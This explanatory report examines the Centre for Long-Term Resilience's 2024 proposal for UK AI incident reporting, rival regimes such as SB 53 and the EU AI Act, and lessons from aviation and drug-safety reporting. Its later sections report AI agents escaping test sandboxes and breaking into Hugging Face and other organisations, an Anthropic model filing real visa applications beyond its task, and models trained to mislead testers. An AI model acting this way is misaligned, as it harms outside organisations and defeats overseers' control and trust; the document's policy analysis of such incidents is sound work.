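# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 proposal for AI incident reporting in the UK

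## What the 2024 report argued and recommended

In incident reporting, a body routinely collects reports of things that have gone wrong, analyses them, acts on them and shares the lessons. Aviation and medicine have long relied on it. An AI incident is an event in which the failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reporting can be mandatory, meaning required by law, or voluntary. Either kind can be confidential, with the collecting body protecting the reporter's identity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for such systems as a way to learn from failures and hold someone accountable for them, and adds that they were not yet widespread for AI.

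In late June 2024, shortly before the UK general election of 4 July, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Tommy Shaffer Shane. Shaffer Shane was a policy manager at CLTR and is the only author it names. CLTR is an independent, non-profit think tank in London. Its mission is "to transform global resilience to extreme risks" (Janjeva and Mulani, 2023), which it pursues by working with governments on how they make decisions. Verdict reported that CLTR released the paper before the election in the hope that the next government would monitor AI incidents more closely.

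### How the UK regulated AI in June 2024

The UK had no AI statute at the time. In a March 2023 white paper, ministers had chosen what they called a context-based approach. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection, would apply five shared principles to AI within their own fields, and a central government team would keep the overall approach coherent. Ministers kept to this plan in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a consultation response published that February. They gave regulators £10 million to build expertise and asked some of them to set out their approach to AI by 30 April.

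The government decided to wait before legislating. It argued that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but that acting before anyone understood the risks would do harm, so it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It also conceded that highly capable general-purpose models pose problems for a context-based framework, and outlined a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build them.

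Two central government bodies dealt with AI risk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is in charge of AI policy, set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The function's staff keep the government's register of AI risks and, according to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, work out who in government is responsible for each one. The other body was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), now the AI Security Institute, which took over the research of a government taskforce in November 2023. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that AISI would pass information from the frontier of AI development to the risk function. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The AI Security Institute's *Our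 fourth progress report* describes tests of such models in April 2024, which covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of the models' safeguards, and autonomous behaviour.

Officials had risk registers, which list what might go wrong, and tests of what models can do under controlled conditions, but no comparable record of what had already gone wrong once people were using AI systems. Shaffer Shane's subtitle, *Addressing a gap in the UK's regulation of AI*, refers to this gap.

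### The case for reporting

Shaffer Shane argued that incident reporting would support the context-based approach, and the argument is strongest when read that way. Ministers had put off legislation until they understood the risks better, so they needed a way to gather evidence. Shaffer Shane complained that DSIT risked learning of new kinds of harm from the news.

A steady flow of reports would let the government correct its rules. Suppose a regulator issues guidance on AI in recruitment, and reports of the same kind of unfair rejection keep arriving over the next year. Either the guidance is not working or employers are ignoring it, and the regulator can find out which. Without the reports, it may go on believing that the guidance works.

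Another reason is speed, because someone has to coordinate the response to a major incident within hours or days. Shaffer Shane wanted an investigation into root causes to follow, with lessons for every sector. Sharing lessons across sectors matters more for AI than for most technologies. A bank and a hospital seldom buy the same machinery, but they may well build on the same language model, so one may find a fault that the other doesn't know about.

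The last use is early warning, because small harms can be the first sign of larger ones. Shaffer Shane proposed that AISI and the Central AI Risk Function use incident reports in their risk assessments. For example, a laboratory finding that a model can deceive its users carries more weight if users have already complained of being deceived.

Shaffer Shane also claimed that a broad consensus of experts, the US and Chinese governments, and the EU backed incident reporting. This is plausible as a claim about the principle, and the EU's AI Act does require some companies to report serious incidents. But agreement on the principle has not produced much law. Two years later, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) still described mandatory reporting for AI as narrow in scope and fragmented across jurisdictions. The claim that incident reporting is a "proven" safety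 mechanism relies on aviation and medicine, where its record needs to be examined separately.

### What DSIT would not see

The executive summary names four kinds of incident that DSIT would miss. The first is the failure of a highly capable foundation model, meaning a model that is trained on very large amounts of data and that other firms adapt to many tasks. Shaffer Shane's examples are bias and discrimination, and "misaligned agents", AI systems that act on their own to pursue goals their makers did not intend. Under sector-by-sector regulation, a single flaw in a model could appear as a lending complaint and as an odd triage decision in a clinic, and the financial and health regulators would have no reason to connect the two.

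Failures in the government's own use of AI can also go unnoticed. A faulty system could cut off someone's benefits, contribute to a miscarriage of justice or give students the wrong exam marks. The people affected cannot switch to another provider, and the body that runs the system would have to admit its own fault.

Misuse differs from both, because the AI system may be working as designed. Shaffer Shane mentions disinformation campaigns and the development of biological weapons, and adds that such cases may need an urgent response. The company that runs the model will often be the first to detect them. If it closes the user's account and tells nobody, the user can move to a competitor's model and DSIT won't know about the misuse.

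The remaining kind is harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. People trust these systems deeply and tell them a lot about themselves, and Shaffer Shane feared that this could lead to abuse, manipulation, radicalisation or dangerous advice. The paper cites a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023. These conversations are private, so no one else sees them unless a relative finds them or the company looks for them.

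Shaffer Shane argues that sector regulators would not fill these gaps. Some will collect some incident reports, but nobody combines them into a central, up-to-date picture, and the reports are unlikely to capture the novel harms of frontier AI. The executive summary presents this second point as a finding and does not review each regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, expressed a similar view to a UK parliamentary committee. He said the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", with very few rules on developing, hosting or selling it. The gap remained in 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 44 UK provisions across four areas of AI governance, of which two concern serious incidents. That November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's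 *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed mandatory incident reporting among the country's gaps.

### The figure of 10,000 incidents

The executive summary opens with the statement that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* traces this figure to a database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The database is the AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD launched in 2023. Much of the press coverage repeated the figure, but it means less than it seems to.

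Software compiled the list automatically. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method used at the time of CLTR's paper and until November 2024. Software from Event Registry, a news-tracking company, processed more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. It picked out pairs of names in each sentence, such as a company and its product, and a language model estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving that pair. One of the OECD's examples is a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to stop at a junction and killed a man. The software could store this as an AI incident linking "Tesla" and "Autopilot".

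In tests, 89% of the items the classifier flagged were real incidents (its precision), and it caught 90% of the real incidents (its recall). At that precision, about 1,100 of every 10,000 entries would be false alarms. Precision could have been higher in daily use, because the developers tested on negative examples that closely resembled incidents, which made the test hard. It could also have been lower, because real news contains far fewer incidents per sentence than a test set does.

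The definition of an incident matters more than the error rate. At that time, the monitor counted "potential harm" and "deviations from expected performance" as well as actual harm, and its lowest severity grade, "hazard", included hypothetical and future dangers. It also defined AI broadly enough to include simple statistical credit scoring. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined the database as it stood on 1 August 2024, about five weeks after CLTR published its report, and found that 25% of entries were labelled "future threat". If CLTR's count included those entries, about 2,500 of the 10,000 "incidents" had not happened. That share is itself rough, because the model that graded severity scored only 76% in tests.

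The same day, Ledford also drew on the AI Incident Database, a rival list built from public submissions. It held 721 incidents, compared with the more than 10,000 that CLTR took from the OECD. Both lists covered the same technology and relied on the same press, so most of the difference must come from how each project searches for incidents and what it counts as one.

The entries on the OECD list vary widely. Computing's examples include a government algorithm that wrongly flagged about 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud, a faked video of Keir Starmer abusing staff, and Network Rail's use of facial recognition on station passengers. The facial recognition may well be objectionable, but nothing in Computing's description suggests that the system failed. The total also counts each entry once, however many people it affected, so the benefit fraud error adds no more to it than the faked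 video.

The monitor also misses incidents. When the OECD launched it, the organisation called the incidents that reach the media "only the tip of the iceberg". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats that news reports cover only a subset of incidents, and adds that the OECD does not independently verify the reports. Subjects that interest journalists are overrepresented. Ledford says entertainment is probably one of them, citing the Hollywood strikes, which drew heavy coverage regardless of the actual exposure to harm.

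A count like this cannot yield a rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems were running or how often people used them. It is also a poor guide to trends, since a rise may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering technology. For this reason, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how media attention moves between themes. The OECD has since changed its method and is re-annotating older entries, so a search of the monitor now may not return the total that CLTR cited.

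The figure shows that the press carries many stories of harm or danger from AI, but not that deployed systems have failed 10,000 times, which is how the summary presents it. Shaffer Shane's argument still largely holds, because a government with no better source than an automated search of newspapers has a fair reason to want its own records.

### Three steps for DSIT

Shaffer Shane recommended three immediate steps, all of them for DSIT.

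The first is a system through which the government reports incidents in its own use of AI in public services. Shaffer Shane calls this "low-hanging fruit" and suggests building on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), under which UK public bodies publish descriptions of the algorithmic tools they use. The extension would add a framework for reporting what went wrong with those tools. Reports could go directly to a government body and possibly to the public. This is the easiest step because the government already runs the systems and can instruct its own departments, whereas a duty on private companies would probably need an Act of Parliament.

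The second recommendation is to commission regulators and consult experts to confirm where the most worrying gaps are. Regulators would report which AI incidents they already hear about and which fall outside their remit, and experts would help judge which omissions matter most. Shaffer Shane also wanted the exercise to establish who would have to participate in a working regime and what incentives they would need. The recommendation is cautious, since Shaffer Shane had identified four blind spots but wanted the government to check them before building anything large.

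The third recommendation is to build capacity within DSIT to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The new staff could sit in the department's central function and would start with whichever gap regulators and experts had found most urgent. The database might eventually take in every AI incident report that UK regulators receive. A pilot lets officials find out which questions on a form people can answer before thousands of organisations have to fill it in.

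### An illustration: a benefit payment stops

The case below is an illustration, with an invented fault and invented numbers.

A benefits department uses an AI system to compare claimants' earnings with what they have declared. When the two differ, the system stops the payment and sends a letter. In April the supplier updates the software, and the new version counts a wage twice if an employer pays it early because of a bank holiday. Over three weeks, 4,000 people lose a payment they are entitled to.

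A caseworker is the first to notice the fault, after eleven people who all work for the same supermarket ring within two days. The department switches off the automatic stops and restarts the payments. This is an incident because people have missed their rent, but it would have been a near miss if the caseworker had found the fault in a trial run, before anyone lost money.

The department now files a report, linked to the ATRS record it has already published about the tool. The report names the software and its version, describes the harm and gives the dates, which take some care. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the European Commission's reporting form separates the day an incident began, the day it ended and the day somebody detected it. This incident was detected three weeks after it began. The number of people affected is even harder to give, because the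 department knows of eleven on day one and will need to send the true figure later.

The report reaches the new team in DSIT, which first checks who else uses the software. Two councils use it for housing support, and the team warns them the same afternoon. It then investigates why the supplier's tests included no wages paid early, and why three weeks passed before anyone at the department saw a pattern. The team sends its findings to every public body that buys similar tools, and to the Central AI Risk Function for its register.

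Finally, the team publishes a short account without any claimant's details. Someone who lost a payment and never rang can learn why, and an advice charity can check whether its clients are among the 4,000. In Shaffer Shane's outline, publication is only a possibility, and a department with an embarrassing fault would have reasons to argue against it.

### What the recommendations leave undecided

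The illustration works because everyone in it chooses to cooperate, but the executive summary does not settle whether they would have to. It proposes no legal duty on companies to report and no penalty for failing to report. It sets no deadline and no threshold of harm, so the caseworker could not tell whether one wrongly stopped payment is enough or whether it takes a hundred. It also leaves near misses and the protection of people who report against their employer's wishes for later.

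More detailed designs were already available. Three months earlier, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, had published *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which proposed a system for the United States that combines mandatory and voluntary reports from organisations with reports from ordinary citizens. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the EU's AI Act has a graduated schedule of deadlines backed by fines. Still, it was reasonable to ask DSIT to consult before fixing the details, because many of them were unsettled in 2024 and remain so. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as open questions which parts of a report should be mandatory and how much detail about causes an initial report should include.

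The most serious omission is the lack of duties on companies. Of the four blind spots, the government controls only its own use of AI. Private firms hold most of the information DSIT would need about a misaligned agent, a misused model or a dangerous AI companion, and none of the three steps requires them to share it. Until a later rule required this, a pilot database would probably consist of the public sector's own mistakes, whatever regulators happened to pass on, and news reports.

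## How the report was received and the rival views on AI incident reporting

The Guardian covered the paper when it came out, and the trade press also reported on it. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* and Government Technology's *Government needs AI incident reporting system, says think tank* repeated its warning about what DSIT would miss. Computing reprinted Shaffer Shane's remark to The Guardian that the lack of reporting left the government "blind to the incidents that are emerging from AI's use".

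*AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*, an article from the trade publisher Foundry, described the reaction among people in the industry as "mixed but broadly positive". The most favourable response came from Ivana Bartoletti, co-founder of the think tank Women Leading in AI and chief privacy and AI governance officer at Wipro, an IT services company that could have to comply with reporting rules and also advise clients on them. Bartoletti called incident reporting "a key part of AI governance" and thought that analysis of incidents could shape regulation.

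Ekaterina Almasque, a general partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, backed the proposal in Computing, arguing that private money goes where the rules are clear and stable. But Almasque doubted the comparison with aviation and medicine, saying AI will spread into every sector and make each incident harder to track. Almasque also warned against "drowning all parties involved in red tape".

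The other comments came from Foundry's article. Veera Siivonen of Saidot, which sells AI governance software, asked for a balance between regulation and room to experiment, which is compatible with most approaches. Nayan Jain, head of AI at the digital studio ustwo, preferred to govern AI products industry by industry. Crystal Morin, a cybersecurity strategist at the security company Sysdig, argued that existing rules were adequate.

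Nobody appears to have published a substantial critique of the paper. The responses to it are press comments of a few sentences, mostly from people with a commercial stake in AI or its governance. The more serious arguments are in proposals for other reporting systems, most of them written with the United States or the EU in mind.

### Whether existing rules are enough

Morin argued that AI-specific rules for reporting security incidents "seem unnecessary" when laws such as NIS2 exist. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72.

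There is a good case for relying on rules like these. If hackers break into a hospital's AI system, the hospital already knows whom to notify and how quickly. Under a separate AI regime, it would have to file a second report while still dealing with the attack, and its lawyers would have to decide whether the software counts as AI. Expertise is another reason to favour industry-specific rules, as Jain does, since a medical regulator can judge a wrong dose better than a general AI office can.

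However, Morin's claim concerns only security incidents. A benefits system can stop the wrong payments, or a chatbot give dangerous advice, without being attacked. NIS2 also isn't UK law, although the UK has its own cybersecurity regulations.

Even within security, existing procedures may fit badly. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, argues that attempts to adapt them to AI security reporting are "doomed to fail" because the procedures cannot handle the distinctive characteristics of AI systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives a more concrete reason. In October 2026, three US federal agencies published voluntary guidance that separates cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information, from "control incidents", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its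 operator's safeguards. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department said its systems were never compromised, so a law triggered by intrusions would probably miss the event.

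Shaffer Shane accepted that existing regulators would collect some incident reports and proposed asking them what they already hear about. The disagreement with Morin and Jain is over whether someone in central government should also see all the reports together.

### Two designs for a new regime

CSET's March 2024 brief, by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, is the closest to CLTR's proposal. Dixon and Frase wanted to bring mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports into one national framework, in which the voluntary channel would cover incidents that the law did not require anyone to report. They called the framework "federated", meaning that a central authority would set minimum requirements and each agency would adapt them to its own field.

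Their best argument is that data collected in different ways is hard to compare. In 2023 volunteers were running two databases meant to record AI harms of every kind: the AI Incident Database, with 547 incidents in September, and the AIAAIC Repository, with more than 1,100 entries in July. Their editors had developed different classifications and recorded different information, so researchers could not easily compare the two. If every regulator designs its own form, official reports will have the same problem, and agreeing on a standard afterwards will be much harder.

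Shaffer Shane also wanted central collection of reports and investigation of root causes. A DSIT database that might eventually hold every regulator's reports would need something like CSET's common standard. The main difference is that CSET's framework includes a legal duty on organisations to report, while CLTR's immediate steps start with the government's own systems. Dixon and Frase would also give serious cases to an independent investigation agency, while Shaffer Shane would build that capacity inside DSIT. CSET's approach is better here, because DSIT makes AI policy and would sometimes be investigating the results of its own decisions.

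*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much narrower system for the United States. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose unacceptable risks, such as helping with large cyber attacks or biological weapons. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case.

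Suppose a company has claimed that its model cannot help a technically able person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. If the company learns that such a person has done so with the model's help, it would have 24 hours to report the incident to a government agency, even if no damage followed. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, inspect the model and require every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

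This definition is useful because companies know in advance what counts as an incident. But they write the claims themselves, so a company that claims little will rarely have anything to report unless officials check the cases before release.

Ortega defends the narrow scope by comparing frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where the worst failures can kill thousands of people within months. The regime would place a minimal burden on companies whose systems pose no such threat. Ortega conceded that the systems publicly available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger. That concession is now out of date, because in August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks on its own.

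Shaffer Shane shares Ortega's concern about biological weapons and misaligned agents, but Ortega's regime would leave out stopped benefit payments, unfair exam marks and harmful AI companions. It would also cover only publicly released systems. Ortega notes in a footnote that companies could in principle write national security cases for systems used internally too, a point that became important after events in 2026.

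### How reporting laws handled the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models.

The most directly relevant law in the United States was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. According to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer has 15 days to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident".

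The breach was not a reportable incident under California's AI law. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan gave the threshold for catastrophe as 50 people dead or injured, or a billion dollars in damage. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, agreed that the breach had not met the threshold and said the state knew about it through voluntary disclosure. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's new reporting portal had received any reports, Snow did not name one.

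The emergency office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but it does little to defend this one, because the company's own system carried out the intrusion.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law (DLA Piper, 2025). A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report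 on the hijacked German wiki*, these include five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree over whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable and that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably fell outside the regime, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web points to a related gap. The duties in Article 55 begin once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model. The duty to report could therefore depend on which model caused the harm, even if the harm to the victim is the same.

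Later cases were no more consistent. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did file one after its agents took over a German wiki, though nobody had shown measurable harm. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

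The case shows how thresholds can fail in two AI-specific laws, SB 53 and the AI Act, but it does not by itself show that general cybersecurity law fails. It even gives Morin some support, because KQED reports that Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests. But Hugging Face could report only that an automated attacker had broken in. OpenAI held the evidence that the attacker was its own test agents, and cybersecurity laws mainly require the attacked organisation to report.

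### Near misses, internal tests and smaller models

The breach prompted *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. Kara concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such failures or that independent investigators examine them. California's reporting threshold was too high to cover the breach. The EU authorities received a notification, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry.

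Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Cases that were serious enough would go to independent investigators. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it. Officials would check that developers had fixed what went wrong.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows why independence matters. OpenAI gave access to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but Mission Local reports that it restricted them to an 18-day period, 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, so they could explain much more about the agents than about the company.

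Near misses are harder to handle because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a duty to report every attempted escape would overwhelm the regulator. At the California hearing, Anthropic's Kyla Guru said the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs after the Hugging Face breach and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. A regulator could manage three reports, but nobody knows how many of the other logs would count as near misses. The federal guidance that Hoefer describes counts an event as a near miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

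GovAI and CLTR agree on the need for early warnings and root-cause investigation. Kara's brief goes further by putting duties on companies, but its narrower focus on frontier developers means it would do little to help a claimant whose benefits have stopped.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to that focus on frontier developers. Their October memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab responds to New York's RAISE Act, which defines frontier models by the cost and computing power of their training. They argue that a compute threshold cannot account for agents, because a modest model that can browse the web and control a computer may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They would instead judge risk by a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it is used.

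Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause a second problem because the developer may never find out what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. They want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy a model. Better reporting rules would not solve another problem they raise, which is that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. They say scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

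Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted by KQED, he warned that a focus on the most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

Shaffer Shane's position on scope is closer to Matias and Zhang's than to GovAI's, because an AI companion or a benefits system need not run on a frontier model. That broader scope would bring the red tape that worried Almasque, since a duty on every business that deploys an agent would reach firms with no safety staff. Matias and Zhang do ask for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, but their reason is that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

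### Where the proposals conflict

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven choices in the design of a reporting system, beginning with its goal. Much of the disagreement comes from differing views of that goal. Officials who mainly want to learn from failures need many candid reports, including reports of events that hurt nobody, while those who want to hold companies to account need fewer reports, but ones that include names and dates and can lead to penalties.

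The main dispute over who must report is whether the duty should fall only on frontier developers or on everyone who deploys AI. A law covering only a handful of developers is easier to pass and enforce, and SB 53 shows that a legislature can pass one, but such a law would not cover most of the systems on CLTR's list. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

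What triggers a report matters more, because a badly chosen trigger can make the rest of the law ineffective. California requires a report only after grave harm, Ortega would require one when there is evidence against a safety claim, and GovAI would include near misses. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That change would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it probably wouldn't cover an agent that evades controls only inside its developer's own network, where an early warning would be most useful.

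Who receives incident reports affects how they are used. A national security agency can act quickly and keep secrets, but it is poorly suited to publishing lessons for hospitals and councils. An independent investigator can publish those lessons, though it may lack the power to order changes. Shaffer Shane's choice of DSIT makes coordination easier. Reports to the emergency office under SB 53 stay with the state instead of going to the public.

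Companies that report incidents may also need legal protection. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* therefore proposes safe harbours to shield companies from legal liability arising from their participation, and GovAI would pilot them. A broad safe harbour could leave victims without a remedy, so a pilot seems wiser than a general promise. The Commission has taken a smaller step by stating in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

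Employees need a different kind of protection, and SB 53 includes some for staff of frontier developers. The employment lawyer Will Burrows told Foundry's journalists that UK workers who alert their employer to lawbreaking or danger are already protected against retaliation, but that those who go to DSIT first may not be. He said the law would have to change before those workers could rely on protection.

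## What aviation and medicine show about incident reporting

Shaffer Shane called incident reporting "proven" and, as quoted in Computing, credited it with "a transformative role" in aviation and medicine. The executive summary does not explain how the two industries collect reports or what the reporting achieved. There is good evidence that reports reveal hazards, but it is much harder to show that fewer people get hurt as a result.

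### How UK aviation divides the work

Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* compared Shaffer Shane's proposed hub to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The comparison is only partly accurate, because UK aviation splits the work between three bodies and the AAIB only investigates.

The AAIB is part of the Department for Transport and separate from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates the industry. Airlines and pilots report accidents and serious incidents directly to the AAIB. According to AAIB (2026), it received 783 notifications in 2025, opened 80 investigations and logged another 131 cases for the record only. It made nine safety recommendations that year, and the industry took 97 significant safety actions of its own as a direct result of AAIB investigations.

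Less serious aviation events go to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). UK law lists the types of occurrence that people in the industry must report, according to the CAA's *Safety reporting and Just Culture*. The CAA says it receives tens of thousands of these reports every month, and it is piloting AI to help staff process them.

The third body, CHIRP, is a charity that takes confidential reports from people who fear retribution or who have already complained to their employer without success. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) counts 489 accepted reports, about two-thirds of them from cabin crew, handled by the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff. The CAA pays for the whole aviation programme but does not learn who the reporters are. Reports about fatigue and rosters led CAA staff to look more closely at certain companies, some of which then changed their policies. CHIRP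 can't describe many of these cases because the details might identify the reporter, so outsiders can't verify some of its successes.

Investigators avoid questions of blame so that people will tell them what went wrong. The AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2021* states that the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. A pilot who misread an instrument may be the only person who knows why. If the pilot could lose their licence by answering honestly, a lawyer will advise silence, and the next pilot may misread the same instrument. Investigators also need to be separate from the regulator, because the regulator's own rule, or a check it failed to make, may have contributed to the crash.

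### From a report to a corrected chart

The American equivalent of CHIRP is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It grew out of an accident on 1 December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the way into Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

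The FAA paid for the new system but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would put people off reporting.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days and can telephone the reporter if something is unclear. In 2023, someone reported a problem with the charts for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. The analysts sent the FAA a notice that left out the reporter's identity. An FAA office compared the charts and found that the en-route chart and the one controllers used gave different directions for the pattern. The office alerted the Chicago control centre and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. NASA could not have ordered the correction itself, because it has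 no authority over the charts.

ASRS staff return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and eventually destroy the original report. The reporter keeps the returned strip as proof of filing, because the FAA will waive a fine or licence suspension for someone who reports within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

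Since 1976 ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports go into a public database, research studies and a monthly newsletter. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA does not verify the reports. The lack of verification hardly matters when a report prompts somebody to check a chart, but it makes the totals a poor measure of how dangerous flying is.

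### Yellow Card and NHS reporting

In medicine, noticing that something has gone wrong is often the hardest part. The UK set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, to collect reports of suspected side effects of medicines. The scheme is now run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Patients and health professionals report voluntarily, but drug companies must report by law. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction. MHRA staff look for reactions reported more often than expected with a particular drug, and can then change its warnings, restrict who takes it or withdraw it.

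The scheme worked well in spring 2021. By the end of March the MHRA had 79 reports of blood clots with low platelet counts after about 20 million doses of AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine. No clinical trial of ordinary size could have detected a reaction that rare. On 7 April the government's vaccine advisers recommended offering healthy people under 30 a different vaccine where possible. The advisers could weigh the risk because they knew how many doses people had received, the kind of figure that press counts of AI incidents lack.

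Most adverse drug reactions never reach a reporting scheme. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

The NHS collects a broader class of events, such as falls, wrong doses and delayed diagnoses. Staff record them on local systems that feed a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. This service replaced an older database that received around two million reports a year. A national team reviews the most worrying reports and can issue alerts that list actions hospitals must take.

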